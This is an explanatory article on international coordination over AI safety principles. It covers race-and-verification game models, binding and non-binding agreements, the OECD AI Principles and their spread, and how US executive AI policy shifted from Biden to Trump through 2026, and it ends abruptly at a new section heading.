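# International coordination on AI safety principles and the role of national executive policy

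## What governments try to agree on, and what an executive can promise alone

National governments are trying to agree on principles for how people should build, test and use artificial intelligence (AI) safely. These principles are general standards of conduct, such as transparency, accountability, safety and respect for human rights. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted the first set agreed between governments. Since then governments have added a code of conduct from the Group of Seven (G7), a series of AI summits, a Council of Europe treaty, new United Nations bodies and direct talks between the United States and China.

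Presidents, prime ministers and their ministries negotiated nearly all of these texts, few of which have legal force. The texts therefore depend on national executive policy, which is what heads of government and their ministries decide without new legislation, through executive orders, export controls, agency mandates and diplomatic positions. An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies. The next president can revoke it, as Donald Trump did in January 2025 with Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI.

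### Why governments want common principles

AI models cross borders easily. A company can train a model in one country and sell access to it in a hundred others on the same day, and once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can copy them. A government that regulates only domestic developers leaves its citizens exposed to systems built under other countries' rules. Differing rules also raise developers' costs, since a developer may have to pay for one set of tests for the EU and another for South Korea.

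States also fear falling behind. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a paper on artificial general intelligence, models a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a rivalry coefficient, ψ. If ψ is greater than zero, a state that pauses alone becomes less secure while its rival continues, however good the reasons for pausing.

Different AI problems give countries different incentives to cooperate. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle strategic dilemmas, pairs common AI problems with classic games from game theory. Setting a technical standard is a coordination game, in which each country mainly wants to match the others, so no country gains much by leaving once a text exists. Adopting a safe practice is a stag hunt, in which all do best if all cooperate but a country that cooperates alone does badly. A capability race is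 a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by advancing, whatever the other does.

### When a shared promise changes behaviour

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the AI race between two countries. Each country chooses whether to pause or advance its frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability at a given time.

| | Country B pauses | Country B advances |
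|---|---|---|
| **Country A pauses** | A 2.5, B 2.5 | A 0.6, B 3.2 |
| **Country A advances** | A 3.2, B 0.6 | A 1.0, B 1.0 |

Each country's payoff is the value it would have if it survived, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, minus its costs. Survival is worth 1. Strategic control is worth 4, and the two countries split it evenly unless one advances alone and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A joint pause therefore yields 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 for each country, while secretly advancing alone yields 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan chose the values for illustration and states that no evidence establishes how much survival or control is worth, so the order of the payoffs is more reliable than their size.

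If B pauses, A gets 2.5 by pausing and 3.2 by advancing. If B advances, A gets 0.6 by pausing and 1.0 by advancing. A does better by advancing in either case, so a promise alone doesn't change the outcome, and both countries end up with 1.0 instead of the 2.5 they would each get if both paused.

Verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping its promise, can change this. If the country that kept its word discovers the cheating early enough to restart its own programme, the cheater gets the race payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2. At a 32% chance of such discovery, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying. Inspections therefore don't need to be nearly perfect to deter cheating, but neither country will accept monitoring whose burden exceeds the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause over a race. At that detection rate, 68% of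 attempted breakouts would still succeed, and a race remains a stable outcome if each side expects one.

Deterrence also weakens over time in Gan's example. A follower six months behind needs about 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. But computing power keeps growing during a pause, so after two years the catch-up time has dropped to 5.74 months. At the assumed cost of monitoring, the agreement is sustainable only until month 18.9.

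*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that states could abandon a verified agreement overnight, but argues that verification makes it harder for a defector to build a large lead, so a state gains less by leaving.

If a lone breakout is instead as dangerous as a full race, with a 40% chance of catastrophe, the cheater gets 2.2 instead of 3.2, and the country left waiting gets 0.4 instead of 0.6. Cheating on a partner who complies is now worse than complying (2.2 against 2.5), but pausing while the other races is still worse than racing (0.4 against 1.0). So each country will do what it expects the other to do. In this case, a public promise can change behaviour with little or no inspection, provided the other side believes it.

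Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call this situation "Trust". They contrast it with "Preemption", which prevails when two states are nearly level and in which racing is the only stable outcome. In their model, states move out of Preemption mainly because of how bad they believe it would be to lose control of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. They think this concern is growing, and cite expert statements, government actions and opinion polls. The polls are weak evidence of what a president or a politburo would accept.

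### Safety principles and rights principles

International AI texts usually cover both safety and rights. Safety principles concern whether a system works as intended and stays under control. They cover testing before release, human control, and protection against misuse such as help with cyberattacks. Rights principles concern what people can claim from those who use AI on them, namely privacy, non-discrimination, and a remedy, meaning a way to challenge a harmful decision and have it corrected.

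In police face-matching software, principles such as safety, non-discrimination, human control and privacy overlap and can conflict. Measuring the error rate separately for each ethnic group tests both whether the software is safe and whether it discriminates. Requiring an officer to confirm every match before an arrest provides human control, and if the officer also records the reasons, a wrongly arrested person has something to contest in court. But that record also contains faces and movements, so keeping it for long creates a privacy problem.

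Fear of rivals is less of an obstacle to protecting rights, because a government can protect its own citizens from biased policing whatever its rivals do. Limits on frontier AI development are hard for one country to keep alone.

### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

Treaties and executive agreements are binding under international law, but declarations, codes, standards and political commitments are not. The nonbinding instruments differ in how definite their promises are.

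| Instrument | What it is | Who can make it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A statement of shared views or aims, often issued at a summit | Heads of government or ministers | Any government, by disowning or ignoring it |
| Code | A list of practices for companies or agencies to follow | Governments draft it; companies or agencies adopt it | The drafters, by withdrawing it; each adopter, by ceasing to follow it |
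| Standard | A technical or management specification | Standards bodies, with experts from industry and government | The issuing body; users can drop it unless a law or contract requires it |
| Political commitment | A specific promise between governments | A head of government, a ministry or an agency | Any participant, at will |
| Executive agreement | A binding agreement that a US president makes without the Senate's treaty vote | The president, under a statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers | The president, within the agreement's terms and international rules on withdrawal |
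| Treaty | A binding agreement between the states that consent to it | Governments negotiate and sign; many need their legislature's approval to ratify | Each state for itself, under the treaty's withdrawal terms; US presidents have done so without a Senate vote |

A state that signs a treaty shows that it intends to be bound, and ratification makes it legally bound once the treaty is in force. Only American law distinguishes executive agreements from treaties; under international law, both are treaties. There is a separate dispute over whether AI needs a binding treaty at all.

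The International Law Commission, the UN body that develops and codifies international law, is drafting guidance on non-binding international agreements. In 2026 its drafting committee settled on a working definition, which the committee's chair presented in a statement, *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026). The definition covers a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. The words "as such" leave room for indirect effects, for instance when a court uses a non-binding text to interpret a treaty.

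Governments do not always agree on whether an agreement they have made is binding. The United States regarded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as non-binding, while Iran insisted that it was binding. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, found that 84% of the American joint statements they collected use the word "will", although the State Department advises negotiators to avoid such terms and write "intend to" or "should" instead. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency, told them that the State Department reviews drafts in a simple email exchange, either approving the draft or suggesting a change such as replacing "shall" with "intend to".

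### What a US president can promise without Congress

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, and presidents have largely stopped seeking it. Bill Clinton sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year and Barack Obama about five a year, while Donald Trump sent five in total during his first three and a half years. "You can't pass a treaty anymore," Obama's secretary of state, John Kerry, told a House committee in 2015.

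Non-binding agreements have filled much of the gap. The Constitution does not mention them. Bradley and his co-authors, all law professors, trace the power to make them to the president's control of diplomacy, because the president speaks for the country and telling another government what the United States intends to do is a form of diplomatic speech. The executive branch accordingly claims that it can make such agreements on practically any subject, without prior authorisation or later approval from Congress. Most commentators think the president can make binding agreements on his own authority only on narrower matters, such as recognising governments and settling claims.

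An executive can end such an arrangement as easily as make one. Secretary of State Robert Lansing told senators in 1919 that his understanding with Japan over China was a declaration of policy that would last "as long as the President and the State Department want to continue" it. A successor can drop such an arrangement without a vote and without breaking international law. Some arrangements last anyway. William Howard Taft described one over jurisdiction at the Panama Canal as revocable at will, but later administrations continued to observe it.

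A non-binding promise to other governments does not let a president make domestic law, so the executive has to carry it out with powers it already holds. Obama kept the American side of the Iran deal by waiving sanctions under a power Congress had granted earlier. In 2018 Trump left the deal and restored the sanctions, again without a vote. Promises are harder to undo once a legislature adopts them. Congress wrote the Kimberley Process, a non-binding scheme against trade in conflict diamonds, into a statute, which no president can repeal alone.

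Bradley and colleagues collected more than 3,000 non-binding agreements from about three decades. Over 800 are joint statements and communiqués, the form that summits usually produce. More than 2,400 are formal agreements from 34 agencies, many with numbered articles and amendment clauses. The researchers had to file freedom-of-information requests with more than twenty agencies and sue three departments, and the collection is still incomplete. The Defense Department identified 6,000 documents that matched the request but had released only several hundred. The upward trend in their data could partly reflect better record-keeping, but nearly all the officials they interviewed reported relying more on formal non-binding agreements.

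Foreign partners put less trust in an agreement that a president can make alone and easily leave. An open debate and vote in the legislature shows them how strong the support for an agreement is, and they learn less from a president's word alone.

### The duty to report

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the executive to tell Congress about binding agreements that had bypassed the Senate. Congress extended the Act to some non-binding agreements in December 2022, effective September 2023. The State Department must now send Congress the texts of "qualifying non-binding instruments" every month, state the legal authority for each, and generally publish them within 120 days. An instrument qualifies if one could reasonably expect it to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing.

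The Act's exemptions are wide, covering instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. Bradley and his co-authors expect "instrument" to mean roughly what they call formal agreements. If they are right, the Act does not cover joint statements and communiqués, but it may cover a summit text titled "declaration", because they count declarations as formal agreements.

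The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists a multilateral political understanding on the responsible military use of AI among the reported instruments. The State Department cited only the president's constitutional authority to represent the nation in foreign affairs as the legal basis for that text, as it did for every other non-binding instrument whose legal basis it had published through July 2026.

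Compliance is patchy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its first review in June. According to GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), the State Department reported 311 binding and non-binding texts between October 2023 and March 2025, 90 of them late, and missed the publication deadline about half the time. Agencies still do not need its clearance before they conclude a non-binding instrument. The publisher of Lawfare, a national security law site, sued in March 2026 over missing and late texts, and on 31 August the court allowed most of the case to proceed.

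Even full compliance would give Congress information but no veto. In a report reprinted in the Congressional Record (2022), the Senate committee behind the amendment acknowledged this, calling the Act "only the starting point" and not a replacement for consultation.

### Other governments, and four questions

In the European Union, the procedure that gives the European Parliament a say over treaties does not apply to political agreements, which has raised concerns about the balance between institutions. In the United Kingdom, ministers must lay a treaty before Parliament for at least 21 days before ratifying it, but no such rule applies to non-binding texts. In China, the State Council and its ministries negotiate under Communist Party direction, and only important treaties go to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress for ratification.

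Executives on all sides can make these promises quickly and drop them quietly, so a signing ceremony is weak evidence that the promises will be kept. Four questions are more useful for judging an agreement. Who joined, and did the rival whose conduct matters most stay out? Which of the participants' promises could an outsider check? What did the participants then do, in budgets, rules, tests or published reports? And when a participating government changed course, was the promise kept, weakened or dropped?

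## The OECD AI Principles

On 22 May 2019 the OECD's 36 member countries and six others adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Inside Global Tech's *AI Update OECD Adopts AI Policy Guidelines* (2019) names the six as Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The standard, known as the OECD AI Principles, consists of five principles for everyone who builds or uses AI and five recommendations to governments.

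### The drafting and the American part in it

The OECD began working on AI in 2016, and in May 2018 its digital policy committee decided to form an expert group. According to the background notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the group had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities, and it met twice in Paris, once at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and once in Dubai between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's paper into a draft recommendation and approved it in March, and ministers adopted it in May. American companies took part through a business delegation, and their association, USCIB (2019), welcomed the Recommendation as "not prescriptive".

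Michael Kratsios, then Donald Trump's technology adviser, told the OECD meeting that American officials had worked with partners in the G7 and the OECD to draft the principles. In the same speech, which the website LittleSis reproduces, he said that governments should research difficult issues before proposing regulation. Alexander (2019), in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*, explained for the Commerce Department that the United States could promote a "pro-innovation agenda" at the OECD because its members share democratic values and a commitment to innovation.

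Trump had signed Executive Order 13859, on American leadership in AI, three months earlier. In it he told federal agencies to fund AI research, open up public data and computing power, avoid needless regulatory barriers and train workers. The OECD's recommendations to governments are largely similar, so the United States could accept them without changing its policy. But the order was also meant to protect America's technological lead from rivals, a goal absent from the OECD text, and it does not mention social justice, labour rights or the reduction of inequality, which the OECD principles do.

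The administration did not join every such initiative. Fortune (2019) noted that it had just declined to support the Christchurch Call, a non-binding appeal against online extremism. The administration also stayed out of the Global Partnership on AI, a Canadian and French initiative, until shortly before its launch in June 2020. The partnership joined forces with the OECD in 2024.

### Five principles and five recommendations

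The principles address "AI actors", meaning the organisations and individuals who play an active part in an AI system's life, from design to retirement.

| Principle (2019 heading) | What AI actors should do |
|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Use AI to benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequalities |
| Human-centred values and fairness | Respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including privacy, non-discrimination and labour rights, and keep safeguards such as the capacity for a human to decide |
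| Transparency and explainability | Let people know when they are dealing with AI, and enable those it harms to challenge the outcome |
| Robustness, security and safety | Make sure that systems work properly and pose no unreasonable safety risk, even under foreseeable misuse |
| Accountability | Answer for how their systems work and for respecting the other four principles |

Under the five recommendations, governments should invest in AI research and open datasets, build digital infrastructure and ways of sharing data, and review existing rules while letting developers test systems in controlled settings. Governments should also prepare workers for changes in the labour market and cooperate internationally on technical standards and comparable statistics. None of the recommendations sets a spending target or deadline, or requires a new AI law.

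A state that adheres to the Recommendation makes a political commitment, and the OECD describes "an expectation that Adherents will do their best to implement" it. Adherents have no duty to report on their own conduct. The OECD's digital policy committee does the reporting, on a schedule that has become looser. The 2019 text required a report within five years and "regularly thereafter". The current text requires one within five years of the 2024 revision and then at least every ten years, so if the committee reports in 2029, its next report could come as late as 2039.

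### The G20 version

Less than three weeks after the OECD adopted its text, trade and digital ministers of the Group of Twenty (G20) met in Tsukuba, Japan. The ministers attached "G20 AI Principles" to their statement (G20, 2019), and G20 leaders welcomed the principles in Osaka later that month. Six G20 members had not adhered to the OECD text: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

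The ministers copied the OECD's five principles almost word for word, including respect for "democratic values". China thus supported this wording, although in May MIT Technology Review's *America and its economic allies announce a democratic vision for AI* had contrasted the principles with China's use of face recognition and surveillance against ethnic groups associated with dissent.

The G20 weakened the OECD text to reach this agreement. Its members "support" the five principles but only "take note of" the five recommendations, which governments themselves would have to carry out. The ministers also left out the preamble, all the definitions, and the clause recommending that adherents "promote and implement" the principles. They dropped the instruction to monitor progress as well, so no one was responsible for checking whether China, Russia or any other member acted on the text.

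In 2020 the G20's digital ministers went a little further. Their declaration, reprinted in Eye of Riyadh's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers Agree to Realize Digital Technologies*, expressed support for both halves of the principles and committed each member to advance them "in accordance with national priorities". That wording lets each government decide what the commitment requires. The G20's *Chair’s Statement* (2025), from a task force meeting in Cape Town, still lists the principles among the group's commitments.

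### How the definition of AI spread

The OECD's work has had its clearest effect through its definition of an AI system. Readers can compare the wording with that of later laws, where the definition of AI determines which products the rules cover. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT.

| Wording in 2019 | Wording since November 2023 | Reason for the change |
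|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | The same | None |
| "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | A system can have objectives that nobody wrote down |
| "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", with "content" added to the examples | To stress the role of input, whether from people or machines, and to cover generative AI |
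| "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Clarity, and alignment with other international texts |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems go on changing after release |

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the OECD's new wording on objectives, inference, outputs and environments, but keeps the 2019 phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which the OECD had dropped, and adds that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness". The word "infers" matters most in practice because it excludes a payroll program that only applies formulas its programmers wrote, but not a program that has learned from past applications how to rank job candidates. The Act subjects such recruitment systems to its rules for high-risk AI.

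The Council of Europe's treaty on AI follows the 2023 definition even more closely, differing mainly in its use of "may influence" instead of "can influence". The OECD was not the only source of this common language, since it revised its definition while EU negotiators were finishing the AI Act and chose "physical" over "real" partly to match what others were writing.

Congress copied the OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 and added a description of how AI systems perceive their surroundings and build models. The statute still uses the phrase "human-defined objectives" and doesn't mention "content", so it covers image generators less clearly than the European texts do. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses the newer wording on implicit objectives and inference.

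The definition has also outlasted changes of government. Joe Biden and Donald Trump disagreed about what agencies should do about AI, but Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and Trump's January 2025 order both refer to the 2020 statute for the meaning of the term. The OECD lists the United Nations as another user of its definition.

### The 2024 revision and the adherents today

OECD ministers revised the rest of the text on 3 May 2024. Under the most important addition for safety, people should be able to safely override, repair or shut down AI systems that risk causing undue harm or show undesired behaviour. In its report on the first five years, the OECD (2024) linked this change to discussions about humans losing control of AI, a main topic at the British AI Safety Summit the previous November. Ministers also added passages on misinformation, deliberate misuse and environmental sustainability.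 They moved the duties to keep records and manage risks from the safety principle to the accountability principle because they apply to all five principles.

The changes to the transparency principle were more mixed. Ministers added data sources to the information that people affected by an AI system should get. But they also put "where feasible and useful" before the passage on plain explanations, which gives companies another ground for withholding an explanation.

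The OECD counts 47 adherents to the principles, up from 46 in December 2023 (38 members and eight others). Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) counted Saudi Arabia as one of ten non-members, which would bring the total to 48. The United States has remained an adherent under presidents of both parties. China and Russia have never adhered and are linked to the principles only through the thinner G20 version.

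### What the OECD knows about implementation

The OECD's main evidence is a survey it has run since 2020. Twice a year it invites a contact person in each participating government to report new AI policies, with details such as budgets and target groups. By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, 850 of them reported by adherents to the Principles and the EU. By then 41 adherents had a national AI strategy, up from a few countries in 2017.

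These figures show that governments have been active on AI policy, but not that the principles caused this activity. OECD's *AI principles* describes the initiatives in the database as ones "that follow the OECD AI Principles", yet the survey collects national AI policies in general. The other 170 initiatives came from places that had not adhered to the principles. The OECD's 2024 report includes a 2016 French law on government algorithms among its examples of progress on transparency, although the law was passed three years before the principles existed. Governments also describe their own policies, and a count of initiatives does not measure whether any of them worked.

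The OECD supplemented the survey with a questionnaire to adherents in December 2023. Few seem to have replied, but most of those that did were positive. The chart of the opportunities they saw in generative AI is based on 17 replies and the chart of risks on seven, although the report attributes views on the main risks to "most Adherents". Some governments said they had trouble turning general principles into practical measures, and others lacked technical knowledge or money.

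Explicit borrowing is better evidence of influence. Italy, South Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that they had built the principles into their national AI strategies. Denmark and Ireland put them into guidelines for their public services.

In February 2026 the OECD added a more systematic measure, the OECD.AI Index. It has 28 indicators in five groups, one for each recommendation to governments (OECD, 2026). The index does not score the five principles themselves, so a country could score well on research funding and skills even if its companies and police ignored transparency. It covers only OECD members, and the OECD warns that it is neither a ranking nor an absolute measure of implementation.

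### Too general to break?

Within a week of the principles' adoption, Fortune called them "mostly fluffy stuff" and compared them to Trump's order, although it still thought the United States was right to join. The criticism has merit. Suppose a bank's AI system rejects a loan application and the bank gives a one-line reason. Under the transparency principle, the bank should give the applicant "meaningful information, appropriate to the context". The bank can argue that one line is enough in this context, and the Recommendation sets up no body to decide whether it is right. Governments have even more room, since several recommendations only list what they "should consider".

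Defenders usually reply that the principles gave governments a common starting point. An opinion piece in The Hill called them a "global reference point" and stressed that they had united countries, including the United States, when governments were wary of international agreements. A stricter text might not have won over the Trump administration in 2019, and it would have had even less chance with China and Russia.

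The record since then supports this reply more for the definition than for the principles. Agreeing on what counts as an AI system is a coordination game, like setting a technical standard, so the definition could spread without enforcement. But explaining decisions, keeping records and testing for bias cost money, which a company or agency saves by skipping them. A common vocabulary is only a first step for these duties, and someone still has to turn them into rules that a court or regulator can apply.

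The OECD has tried to narrow the gap with more detailed advice. It runs a reporting system for companies under the G7's code of conduct, and in February 2026 it issued guidance on how multinationals should check for and deal with AI risks. According to the news site AlgeriaTech, every OECD member, 17 partner governments and the EU backed that guidance, which is also non-binding. Some parliamentarians want to go further. In *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*, Karamanli (2026) presented a draft resolution to the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly that would ask states to align their national AI rules with the OECD principles and ratify the Council of Europe's binding treaty.

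## American executive orders and their effects abroad, 2023 to 2026

Joe Biden's administration tried to turn general principles like the OECD's into instructions for federal agencies and promises from specific companies. It began with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022. The Blueprint had no legal force. It listed five protections: safe and effective systems, freedom from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative.

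In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to red-team their models (attack them on purpose to find flaws), guard model weights, share information about risks with governments and each other, and mark AI-generated audio and images. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

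Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, he required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Section 10 of the order told the White House budget office to set minimum practices for agencies whose AI affects people's rights or safety, and to derive some of them from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (Federal Register, 2023). The practices included notice of AI use, checks for discrimination and human review of adverse decisions. These duties applied only to agencies, and the order created no new right that a person could enforce against the government.

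### What Biden ordered for other countries

Section 11 of the order covered work abroad. Most of its duties had deadlines.

| Duty | Who led it | Deadline | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build an international framework for AI and win foreign support for commitments like those of the American companies | State Department | None | A UN General Assembly resolution (March 2024) and company commitments at the Seoul summit (May 2024) |
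| Plan American work on global technical standards | Commerce Department | 26 July 2024 | A public plan, on the day of the deadline |
| Publish an AI playbook for development work and a global research agenda | State Department and USAID, the foreign aid agency | 29 October 2024 | Both appeared in September 2024 |
| Plan how to encourage other countries to adopt American AI safety guidelines for critical infrastructure | Department of Homeland Security | 26 July 2024 | Domestic guidelines in April 2024, then a plan that the White House counted as complete |

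It is hard to say how much of the first row the order caused. G7 leaders published their code of conduct for AI developers on the day Biden signed the order, so the order cannot have produced it. The same administration did negotiate both, however. The UN resolution and the Seoul commitments came later and fit the order's aims, but many other governments wanted them too.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, produced the standards plan. NIST sorted topics by how ready they were for a standard and listed terminology and testing methods among the most urgent. The plan guided American officials but did not commit any ally. The development playbook adapted NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations, to conditions outside the United States.

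There is less to check on infrastructure, because Biden required the Department of Homeland Security to develop a plan but not to publish it. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reports that agencies completed all the order's 270-day tasks on schedule, which would include this plan, but that is the administration's account of its own work. Both Commerce and Homeland Security then had 180 days to report to the president on what they had done. A report on a plan finished on 26 July 2024 would have been due on 22 January 2025, two days after Biden's successor revoked the order.

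Separately from the order, the State Department launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than 50 governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. Endorsing states pledge to have lawyers review military AI and senior officials oversee high-risk uses, to test systems throughout their life, and to be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. Outsiders can check whether a defence ministry has published such rules, but not whether its units follow them. The February version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the State Department dropped that passage in November.

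### How well the companies kept their promises

Biden wanted foreign companies to make commitments like the American ones, so the American record matters abroad too. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the eight commitments. A company earned a point only if it had itself published sufficient evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, agreed on 75.6% of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

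The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had joined only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
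| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Red-team for every risk the commitments name | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies did best where disclosure also helps sell the product or takes little effort. All 16 earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, though the researchers found no evidence that companies gave the government non-public information through it. The highest score for any commitment, 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models and mostly got the points by default.

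Protection of model weights scored worst, at 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%, so the average cannot exceed 21%.) Some of those eleven may have had good security without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments promised public reporting, so the scores measure what companies disclosed, which can be much less than what they did. The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, because many companies would have tested their models anyway. The researchers want future commitments to specify what evidence counts as compliance, fit each company's role, and require public reports, for example after six months.

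### What survived January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation is in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of measures, according to the US Code notes on CustomsMobile. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which had no counterpart to Section 11 of Biden's order and made it national policy to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance". He asked for an action plan within 180 days and told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

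Much of what agencies had built remained in place after Biden's order was revoked. NIST's Risk Management Framework was based on a 2020 statute and stayed in use, though the administration later asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. In April 2025 the budget office replaced Biden's rules for agencies' own use of AI. The new rules kept the chief AI officers and, for high-impact uses, testing before deployment, human oversight and a way to appeal, but dropped the explicit duty to look for algorithmic discrimination. The Commerce Department kept the AI Safety Institute under a new name. But the White House AI Council, which Biden had created to coordinate the work, lost its legal basis when the order was revoked.

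Abroad, the texts remained in place after many of the officials who were supposed to use them had gone. The Trump administration dismantled USAID during 2025, and the State Department absorbed what remained, so the development playbook lost one of its two publishers within a year of its release. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody withdrew the company commitments. However, the Biden administration, which had collected them, had left office and could no longer follow up on them.

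Some allies welcomed at least one of Trump's reversals of Biden's policies. In the last week of Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including EU members such as Poland. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule.

### Exporting American AI instead of negotiating principles

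Trump's advisers published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. In its third part, on diplomacy and security, they proposed to export American AI to allies, counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, and tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment while pressing allies to match them. They complained that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct. Michael Kratsios, who co-wrote the plan, had presented the OECD principles in 2019 as partly American work. In February 2026 he led the American delegation to the New Delhi summit. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty" among his themes there.

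The administration uses "sovereignty" to mean that a country runs its own AI on systems it buys from American firms. Trump signed three orders alongside the plan, and Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) describes one as creating an American AI Exports Program for "full-stack" technology. A full stack combines chips, data centres, models, security measures and applications. Groups of companies propose packages for particular countries, and the government helps with finance and diplomacy. The order's stated purpose, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, is to have American "technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide. So the administration also wants to spread rules for AI, but through products. A ministry that buys an American model also gets the developer's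 safeguards and terms of use, and has less say over them than over a text it helped to negotiate.

The other half of the approach is Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supplies that AI depends on, which the State Department launched in December 2025. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) explains that the coalition aims to unite trusted partners in competing with China over AI supply chains. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state in charge of it, told the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that the United States had to win races for innovation, market share and secure supply chains. He argued that opponents were using dependency "as a leash".

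The group grew quickly, and by June 2026 it had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean defends the initiative but lists critics' objections that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

In mid-November 2026 some of the members signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) cites the Financial Times's count of nine governments, but the State Department lists ten: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Singapore is missing from the newspaper's list, as reported in InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю*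 (2026).

The signatories agreed to treat the security of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure as a shared responsibility. According to a Chinese news report, 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), these terms cover software, raw materials, ports, energy systems and digital platforms as well as chips. The declaration provides for five working groups but no common list of controlled technologies and no binding export restrictions, so for now outsiders can check little beyond whether the groups meet. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign later that week, though some EU members feared that such broad rules could limit Europe's freedom to regulate technology. China's foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive" circles, and the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily responded with an article titled *A Political Pact Cannot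 Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

The declaration is about who controls the inputs to AI. In 2026, national security officials worried about hacking revived the testing of models for dangerous behaviour, which had been the main subject of Biden's diplomacy.

### Early access to models

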